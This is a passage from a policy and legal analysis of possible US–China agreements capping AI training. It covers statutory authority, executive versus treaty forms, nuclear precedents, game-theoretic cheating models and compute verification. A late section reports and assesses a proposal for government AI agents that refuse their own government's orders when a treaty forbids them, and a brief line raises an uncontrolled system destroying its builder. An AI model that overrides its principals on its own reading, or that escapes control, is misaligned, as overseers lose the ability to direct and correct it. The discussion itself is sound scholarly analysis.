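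The purpose of the statute also favours a broad reading. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), a Justice Department opinion, explains that Congress meant to stop presidents from making arms limitation agreements on their own. If a president negotiated a cap with China for security reasons, many members of Congress would see it as an arms limitation agreement.

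The statute probably does not cover a cap that applies only to civilian developers and leaves the military free to train its own models. But China would have little reason to accept such a cap, because the Pentagon could hire the same companies to continue the work. If the cap also covered military training, the statute would very likely apply. This makes it difficult for a president to act alone, because the statute applies most clearly to the armed forces, where his constitutional power is strongest. It may not cover private companies, but his power over them is weakest.

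Congress rewrote the provision in 1994, and the changes help both sides. The provision once applied to action under "any other law" but now says "any other Act", so a president could argue that he was acting under the Constitution and not an act of Congress, although this would defeat the purpose that the Justice Department described. The rewrite also added the test of military significance, which might exempt a short freeze. But the exception for treaties now cites the clause of the Constitution that requires a two-thirds Senate vote, which makes it harder to argue that the president's power to negotiate is enough.

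The Justice Department made a version of that argument in 1972. Nixon had agreed with the Soviet Union that neither side would break the new missile limits while legislators considered them. The department's lawyers admitted that someone could make a "technical argument" against this arrangement, but they found it lawful because Nixon was working with Congress and asking for its approval. A president could cite their opinion to support a brief AI freeze if he sent the full agreement to Congress at the same time, but not if he meant to avoid a vote.

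The president would also find it harder to carry out the promise. The lawyers advised Nixon that he could cancel government contracts for missile sites and decline to spend the money, though Congress restricted the second power in 1974. A developer that trains a model with its own money in its own data centre has no government contract to cancel.

### Reversal and the Paris Agreement

The usual objection to executive agreements is that the next president can drop them. The best-known example is the Paris Agreement on climate change. Neither house of Congress voted on it, and the United States has now left it twice.

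| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2016 | Obama formally joins the agreement |
| 4 November 2020 | The first withdrawal, under Trump, takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden orders the country's return on his first day in office |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal on his first day back |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

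The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was slow because of the agreement's terms. Trump announced it in June 2017, but no country could give notice until three years after the agreement entered into force, and withdrawal could take effect only a year after notice. The second withdrawal took about twelve months because the three years had already passed. If a training cap had the same terms and took effect in July 2027, a president who took office in January 2029 could not legally leave until July 2031, but might still stop enforcing the cap on the first day in office.

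A short absence from an agreement could matter more for AI than for the climate. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days after its first withdrawal, which was too short a time to change global temperatures noticeably. A developer might complete a large training run in that much time, and the model would still exist after the country rejoined.

The Paris Agreement is an imperfect test of executive agreements. Each country chose its own emissions target and had no legal duty to meet it, so the United States gave up less by leaving than it might by leaving a cap that China was observing. Presidents have also ended treaties that the Senate had approved. Jimmy Carter terminated a defence treaty with Taiwan, and George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Members of Congress sued both times, and the courts declined to stop either president.

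Hathaway would reply that Congress passed no law to implement the Paris Agreement. Trump could reverse Obama's decision with his own signature, but he would have needed both houses to repeal a statute that set emissions limits. This argument applies only to congressional-executive agreements. A sole executive agreement on AI would be about as easy to leave as Paris was, unless its terms delayed withdrawal.

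### What Congress could do in advance

Congress could pass an act authorising an AI agreement in advance, within set limits. The act might name China as the partner, give a range for the training ceiling, require inspections and set an expiry date for the authority. It could also contain the domestic ban and penalties, to take effect when the president certifies that China has begun to apply the same limit. The president could then sign an agreement that took effect immediately and still be acting within Jackson's strongest category. The act would also count as the "further affirmative legislation" that the arms statute requires, provided it clearly covered military systems.

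This has precedents. The Atomic Energy Act sets detailed conditions for agreements on nuclear cooperation, and a 2018 act does the same for sharing data with foreign governments. Under fisheries law, by contrast, the president submits an agreement to Congress, and it takes effect after 120 days unless both houses pass a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of each house to block the agreement.

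Hathaway doesn't accept advance authorisation as a substitute for a treaty, because Congress may have little to do with the agreement that results. China would learn little from a vote in early 2027 about support for a text that negotiators finished a year later. It would learn more from a narrow authorisation, but it would also learn the weakest cap that Washington could accept. A narrow authorisation might also help American negotiators, since they could truthfully say they couldn't accept a demand that the act ruled out.

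Congress could instead promise a quick vote on the finished text. Under the "fast track" procedure for trade agreements, both houses vote on what the president has negotiated, and senators cannot delay the vote indefinitely. *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway, 2009) proposes extending a version of this procedure to other subjects. For an AI cap, it would reduce the Senate requirement from 60 votes to a simple majority and limit the delay. The act creating the procedure would itself probably need 60 votes, and either house could later change its own rules.

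Congress can also make withdrawal harder. A law passed in December 2023 bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and from spending any money on an unauthorised withdrawal. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites the view of Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith that a president's power to withdraw is much less certain once Congress has forbidden it, and that courts would be more likely to hear the case. An act approving an AI cap could contain a similar rule, though no court has decided whether a president must obey one.

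## The case for political commitments and matching national measures

A political commitment needs no vote in either country, so its supporters think rivals should start with one. Two governments can announce it at a summit, try it for a few months, and change or drop it if it works badly. They can also adopt matching national measures without a common text, with each country restricting its own developers for as long as the other does the same.

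### Why governments choose informal promises

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson gave four main reasons for governments to prefer an informal agreement: they can reach it quickly, avoid ratification, keep it out of public view and renegotiate it when circumstances change. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. He made the promise in one evening and refused to put it in writing, and the missiles were gone by the following April.

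Easy revision would be especially useful for a training cap, since two presidents could lower the figure by announcing a new one. They could also promise to observe a cap for six months and then decide whether to renew it. This would let them test the promise with little commitment, provided each side can see enough in six months to judge whether the other is complying. If one side hides its cheating, both may keep renewing the cap while only the other observes it.

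Lipson thought the drawback of this flexibility was that a country stakes less of its reputation on an informal promise than on a treaty, so other governments have less reason to rely on the promise.

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), the legal scholar Kal Raustiala argued that an agreement's strength depends on its substance and structure as well as its legal form. Substance is how far the agreement makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway, and structure is its arrangements for monitoring and penalties. Governments that worry about breaking the law may accept a binding text only after weakening its requirements or the checks on compliance. They can sometimes promise more when the promise has no legal force. In 1987, for example, the countries around the North Sea pledged in a non-binding declaration to cut their discharges of certain pollutants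 by about half by 1995.

By Raustiala's measures, a joint statement by the United States and China that capped training runs and let inspectors into data centres would be weaker in form but stronger in substance than a treaty that committed the two countries to annual talks on AI.

American law also leaves a president freer to make political commitments. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that the executive branch maintains it can make them on practically any topic. The 1961 arms control statute might not prevent them either, because it refers to actions that would "obligate" the United States, and a president could argue that a promise with no legal force does not do so. A president could therefore announce a cap without having the power to make it binding, but would still need legal authority to impose it on private developers.

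### How many such promises the United States makes

Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 non-binding American agreements in two databases. One holds joint statements and communiqués, which governments generally publish. The other holds formal non-binding agreements, many never released by the agencies that made them. To obtain these, the researchers sent freedom of information requests to more than twenty federal agencies and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. They analysed the documents' subjects, the commitments in them and how clearly they ruled out legal force. They also interviewed American officials and surveyed experts and officials from more than a dozen other countries. Many of those countries had also shifted away from binding agreements.

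Binding agreements have become less common. Bill Clinton signed an average of 257 executive agreements a year and Barack Obama 148. The State Department published 108 treaties and executive agreements in its series for 2017 and 62 for 2022. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in 2015 that the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

The count of 3,000 documents is a minimum, because no office kept a complete collection. It also doesn't show how many of the promises governments honored. The history of nuclear weapons offers better evidence of whether governments honor such promises, since Washington and Moscow twice limited their arsenals without a treaty.

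### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to follow. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests, but the other two had more planned, so they kept testing. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of control posts could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American testing for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained, starting on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. Britain made a similar offer.

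The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this freed the United States from its promise but continued the suspension anyway. The three governments never signed a common text, yet none carried out another full nuclear test for almost three years. American scientists secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the administration did not count as tests. A pause on AI training would raise similar disputes, such as whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run.

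The promise not to test weakened before it ended. Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959, then declared the United States free to resume testing but said he would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not begin a major atmospheric series until April 1962.

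The moratorium began about ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer, far sooner than negotiators could have finished a treaty. It stopped the tests while they talked, and in 1963 the three governments agreed on a treaty that banned all but underground tests. But the Soviet Union could prepare in secret and leave the moratorium with almost no warning, which gave it a head start over a rival that had kept the pause in good faith. A training pause would have the same weakness if both countries kept building data centres, since either could begin a very large run as soon as it ended the pause. Cheating would also be harder to notice, because a training run leaves no trace comparable to that of a large atmospheric explosion, which instruments in other countries could detect.

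### The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but started without waiting for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

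Bush hurried because the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of small tactical nuclear weapons in several of its republics. Negotiators had needed nine years to finish START, the treaty on long-range weapons, which he and Gorbachev had signed that July. The informal promises worked much faster. By May 1992 the Soviet tactical weapons outside Russia had been moved there, and by July the United States had finished its own withdrawals.

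Neither side had the right to inspect the other, and the United States never learned exactly how many warheads Russia destroyed. By 2004 American officials were complaining publicly that Russia had not done everything it promised, which Russia disputed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, three decades after the last Soviet ones had left. The United States has also moved away from Bush's promises. Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type of weapon that Bush had removed from them.

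A training cap that lasted as long as the main parts of these initiatives would easily cover the next few years. But Bush and Gorbachev gave up weapons that both men feared losing control of and that had lost much of their military use as Soviet forces left Eastern Europe. Under a cap, two governments would have to give up something they still badly want. Bush and Gorbachev could also order the forces that held the weapons to comply, whereas private companies train most of the leading AI models.

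### What Washington and Beijing have promised on AI

Talks on AI between the US and China in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Since then the two presidents have produced four sets of promises or understandings on AI, which their governments have often described differently.

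| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same promise in nearly the same words | Each government's summary of the meeting |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models away from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI | Remarks by officials |
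| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" | A White House fact sheet and a separate Chinese text |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions, and AI should not take major military action by itself | AI should always remain under human control | A US television interview and a Chinese summary of the meeting |

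The Lima promise is the narrowest, and it is the best documented because both governments published it. It did not define human control or provide a way to check it. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Diplomats negotiated when and how to announce the promise, but each government already wanted to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons.

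Interest in further talks grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping such models from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed the AI dialogue five days after the summit opened. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to a commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

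The September texts match closely but use different names for the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), kept "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

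The vagueness of the incident channel matters more than these differences. The White House fact sheet does not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what either side would have to tell the other. American officials could therefore think China had broken its promise by not reporting a failed safety test, while Chinese officials thought the channel was only for attacks on other countries.

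In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", which would cover far more. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions.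 It attributes the line about human control to Xi alone, and the only joint decision it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Trump described a different result at a White House press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). The fuller Chinese-language account by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" but records no agreement on rules. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima promise because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but there is much less evidence that both governments think they made it.

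Nothing in the four announcements suggests that either government meant to create a legal obligation, and none of them caps training or otherwise limits AI development. The United States tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American developers needed to keep their lead.

As of 5 December 2026, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for the meeting concerns tariffs.

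### Risk reduction or arms control

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, think the talks should stay modest. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share how they test for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Their idea of "parallel" action, in which neither country makes its own safety measures depend on what the other does, comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

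They think the parties should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms", though red lines might come later, once the meetings have built some trust. The Trump administration is also wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants the talks to produce real limits. He favours agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, and he would accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return. On this view, parallel action is inadequate because it can deliver only what each government would do alone.

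Suppose a country that pauses large training runs loses *c* in progress. If it pauses alone, it gains *s* in safety but also loses *r* by falling behind its rival. If both pause, each gains a larger amount of safety, *S*, and neither falls behind. A government will pause alone only if *s* is greater than *c* + *r*, but it would prefer a joint pause to none whenever *S* is greater than *c*. Keeping nuclear weapons under human control meets the first condition, because a country gives up almost nothing by doing so and gives its rival no obvious advantage. A training cap could easily meet only the second, in which case parallel action would never produce it.

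This is an argument against unconditional promises, not against political commitments in general. Eisenhower made his offer conditional on Soviet restraint, and it stopped tests that all three governments wanted to carry out. The United States and China could each adopt a national limit on AI that applied only while the other country kept its own. They would still need some way to check each other's compliance.

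The small number of developers might make matching limits easier to run. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in both countries. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), he suggests the two governments could coordinate outside audits of training runs above a set size, since they could summon the chief executives by name. He probably overstates how readily the companies would comply, since he also notes that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's conditions for military use of its models.

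Supporters of modest talks can reply that governments that trust each other so little have to begin with low-stakes promises. A working incident channel would give each side some evidence of whether the other keeps its word before either risked its lead by agreeing to a cap. But the talks have moved slowly. In the two years between Lima and Shenzhen, their subject widened from nuclear weapons to other major military operations but did not reach the training of AI models. At that pace, the two governments might not begin to discuss a cap until after OpenAI's target date of March 2028.

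## The case that no legal form would bind, and the replies

Sceptics deny that any treaty, executive agreement or political commitment could restrain both countries, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Some believe legal form makes little difference to what a powerful government does. Others believe no limit on AI can work in any form, because cheating would be easy to hide and might let the cheater win the contest. Someone who holds only the first view could still support a joint statement with good inspections.

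### Talk, but sign nothing

*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary published by the free-market R Street Institute shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. It relies on two historical cases. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their battleship tonnage. Japan left the system in 1934 and built freely, after the others had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ warfare programmes in history.

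The R Street Institute expects limits on AI to work less well than limits on warships because AI has no equivalent of tonnage. It argues that the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its abilities, and that a laboratory that obeys a limit looks much like one that breaks it. The institute therefore prefers regular talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, none of which would slow American developers.

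The two cases support different conclusions. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty openly, and its notice took effect only at the end of 1936, so its rivals had time to respond. The Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is more worrying, but that convention had no inspections. The Soviet case shows that a ban without verification is worth little, even if the US Senate has approved it. A limit on training compute would count operations, not parameters, and operations require chips and electricity that inspectors can measure.

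### Would the law bind only Americans?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank. They expect American law to hold American companies to any limit, while Communist Party officials make sure that Chinese companies ignore it. They also think China would gain by slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in models and chips. They compare the noncompliance they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

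This argument assumes that legal form matters a great deal in the United States and hardly at all in China. It therefore counts most heavily against what Hathaway values in a congressional-executive agreement, which is that the statute outlasts the president who signed it. Congress could make the statute lapse if China cheated, but that would help only if the United States detected the cheating. American enforcement is also less certain than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, as Trump's refusal to enforce the TikTok law showed.

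Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to American cloud services. They say computing power isn't amenable to "inspections or ceilings". But a government can't deny chips to a rival without knowing where they go, and the same tracking would help verify a cap. They describe leaks in the present controls, including a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. If the leaks are too large to close, they would weaken denial as well as a cap.

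Michael Kratsios objects to the authority an agreement might create. According to Stan, he rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control" in September, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. His objection probably applies to the Executive Council in MIRI's draft, but it might not apply to a cap that two governments set and checked themselves, since that would need no world body.

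### The argument that international law is powerless

A more sweeping objection is that international law cannot restrain powerful states on anything they care about, and so cannot prevent human extinction if advanced AI threatens it. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States considered the 1994 assurances political rather than legally binding, but Russia also broke a ratified 1997 treaty that recognised Ukraine's borders.

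Critics also cite North Korea, which joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and built a bomb anyway. But its first test came 21 years later. It is hard to tell how much of that delay was due to the treaty, but a cap on AI training would be useful even if it held for only about five years.

The more troubling part of this objection is that leaders may expect to gain by cheating. During the Cold War, neither Washington nor Moscow expected to gain from a nuclear war. Leaders who believe the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others have a much stronger reason to cheat. That belief might be wrong, because an uncontrolled system could destroy its builder too, but they will act on it.

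### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be before an agreement fails. Suppose that each quarter, two governments each choose whether to observe the cap or train in secret. A government receives *T* if it cheats while the other complies, *R* if both comply and *P* if both race, with *T* > *R* > *P*. Once either government discovers cheating, both race from then on.

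Governments usually care less about later payoffs than about present ones. The discount factor, δ, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now. A cheat whom the other side discovers after one period gains *T* − *R* once and then loses *R* − *P* in every later period. In today's terms, the losses add up to δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if they are at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to:

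δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If cheating stays hidden for *k* periods, the cheat collects the extra payoff *k* times before the losses begin. The condition becomes:

δ ≥ [(*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)]^(1/*k*)

With payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.50 if discovering a violation takes one period, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four. In the second case, a government must value a payoff a year away at least half as much as the same payoff today. Most governments are probably that patient about national security, but a leader who expects the agreement to collapse soon may not be.

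*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) derives such a threshold for contracts, assuming that violations are always detected. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies a similar model to AI governance and allows for imperfect alarms. It shows that if nobody can push the cheat's payoff below *P*, no arrangement based on public signals sustains permanent full cooperation better than the threat of a return to racing. Harsher penalties, such as the sabotage that MIRI's draft permits, might therefore make compliance easier to sustain. But the paper does not measure δ or the chance of detection, so the model can't show whether the United States and China would meet the condition.

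### A lead that nobody can reverse

The model does not hold if cheating produces a decisive lead. A secret training run might produce a system that could disable the rival's networks, or speed up research so much that the rival never caught up. The rival would then discover the cheating too late to bring the cheater's payoff down to *P*, and the cheater would keep receiving *T*. Because *T* is larger than *R*, cheating would be the better choice at every discount factor, and a patient government would value the permanent gain even more.

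Deterrence then depends on catching a cheat before its lead becomes decisive. If the chance of catching it in time is *p*, and each outcome is permanent, compliance is rational when *p* is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The ratio is the same as before, but it now sets a minimum probability of detection. With the payoffs above, inspectors would need a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. If leaders valued victory at 21 instead of 5, inspectors would need a 90 percent chance.

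*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause when one is six months behind the other. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to overtake the paused leader. At first it would advance mainly by learning from what the leader had already done, but it would have less to learn as the gap closed. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of detection within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower.

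But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later would catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began a year into the pause and 5.7 months if after two years. Inspectors would have to work faster and would cost more. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring would cost more than either country gained from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months.

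The outlook is worse for countries that start level. If any lead over the rival is decisive, a country that cheats wins immediately, and Gan finds that no finite amount of monitoring can deter cheating. If victory requires a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement between equals could last about a year. These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose as examples, so they are not forecasts. But they do show that the claim that no agreement can work depends on the strong assumption that a small lead wins almost at once.

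Gan also identifies a problem for people who think AI is extremely dangerous. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, a government that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused, so the rival would have little reason to fear getting caught. In Gan's example, about six months of safety research during the pause lowers the risk of racing enough to make the threat to race believable.

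### What inspectors could find

Since 2024, researchers have published several surveys of ways to check a rival's AI development. A government that wanted to exceed a cap could misuse a data centre that inspectors knew about or hide one from them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance at known sites. The three technical methods are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The researchers think that each method could verify compliance by itself if governments fully developed it. For now, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start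 much sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Inspectors could make up for some immature verification technology if governments let them into the buildings that house AI chips. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors could already count chips and install cameras. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to run an existing model but too little to train a large one. Most of the other methods in the survey need years of research.

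Each government would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting AI chips with two security processors, one from each bloc, that lock the device if their outputs differ. They also suggest testing finished devices at random. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, and a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would be inspected.

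Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and conclude that secret data centres are their weakest point. Satellites can usually spot a site with about 10,000 H100 chips, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. If a state tries to conceal its work, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search.

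A hidden site matters more when the cap is low. At the chip speeds MIRI's researchers assume, 10,000 hidden H100s could pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10^27, which 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach and 100,000 would need about four months. A higher cap is therefore easier to verify, but it permits more capable models.

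The sceptics' case is stronger against limits on AI research than against limits on very large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He surveys 28 ways to verify a research ban and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Detecting them will become harder if AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would then employ few people who could report it.

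### AI agents that obey treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose building treaty compliance into the AI agents that governments use. An agent is an AI system that can carry out long tasks by itself. Before acting, it would reason about whether a particular treaty allowed the action, and it would follow its government's instructions unless they required it to break that treaty. For example, an agent that managed a ministry's computing would refuse to start a training run above the agreed cap.

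This could reduce the need for trust, since a government that relied on such agents could not easily order a violation. It might also make monitoring less intrusive, because inspectors could check how the agents were built instead of following everything they did. Maas and Olasunkanmi want international law to attribute the agents' actions to the state that uses them, so that the state could not blame the software.

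But the other country would still have to verify that the government was using these agents and wasn't secretly using a model more likely to help violate the agreement. The proposal also doesn't cover agents used by private companies, which do most frontier training. And it may not be technically possible. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether an AI system can reflect on a legal issue and reach a decision about it. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years of work, developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements, but that doing the same for much more capable systems could be extremely difficult.

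Treaty-following agents would also need a precise text. The September 2026 announcement of an incident channel does not define an "incident", so an agent could not tell what it had to report. A well-drafted political commitment might be precise enough, but negotiators usually define terms more carefully when the text will bind their governments.

### What legal form adds to verification

Verification does not require a ratified treaty. The 1986 Stockholm Document, which was only politically binding, gave 35 countries the right to inspect certain military activities on one another's territory. Satellites can monitor a country without its permission. A binding agreement can still help by stating what inspectors may do and what happens if a government obstructs them.

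Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which member states have no right to refuse short-notice inspections of any facility, and inspectors may interview staff. No state has yet demanded such an inspection. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. If China turned inspectors away, it would then be breaking the agreement, and the United States would not have to prove a secret training run.

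Legal form also affects how long each government expects the agreement to last. In the repeated game, the discount factor δ should reflect the chance that the agreement ends for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as the election of a new president. Suppose a government's patience alone would give it a δ of 0.95. If the agreement has an 85 percent chance of surviving each period, δ falls to about 0.81. If a more durable form raises that chance to 90 percent, δ is about 0.86.

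| Periods before discovery | Lowest δ at which compliance pays | Less durable form (δ = 0.81) | More durable form (δ = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Compliance pays | Compliance pays |
| 2 | 0.71 | Compliance pays | Compliance pays |
| 4 | 0.84 | Cheating pays | Compliance pays |
| 8 | 0.92 | Cheating pays | Cheating pays |

In this example, the more durable form changes the result only when inspectors take four periods to discover cheating. Either form is enough if they work quickly, and neither is enough if they are very slow. The added durability would also do little if cheating could produce a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

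A durable form can even weaken deterrence if it delays the response to cheating. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to overtake the leader, and affordable monitoring uses up almost seven of them, leaving about five to respond. A treaty that required six months' notice before the leader resumed training would, from its first day, fail to deter cheating, unless it also allowed immediate suspension when inspectors found cheating. An American statute could cause the same delay if only Congress could lift the cap.

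## How long arms control treaties have taken to enter into force

Arms control treaties have taken between two months and sixteen years to enter into force after signature, and some never have. The table below covers the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, and four multilateral treaties. It counts days from signature or, for multilateral treaties, from the date they opened for signature. The last column gives each treaty's longest stage since talks began. Most of the dates come from the treaty texts, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Treaties and Agreements* and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

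| Treaty | Talks began | Signed or opened | In force | Days between | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 66 | Negotiation |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 612 | Negotiation |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | 1,080 | Domestic consent, narrowly |
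| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 130 | Negotiation |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Spring 1974 | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 6,005 | Settling verification after signature |
| SALT II | November 1972 | 18 June 1979 | Never | – | Negotiation |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Autumn 1980 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 176 | Negotiation |
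| START I | 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 1,223 | Negotiation |
| START II | 1992 | 3 January 1993 | Never | – | Domestic consent |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 1,567 | Negotiation |
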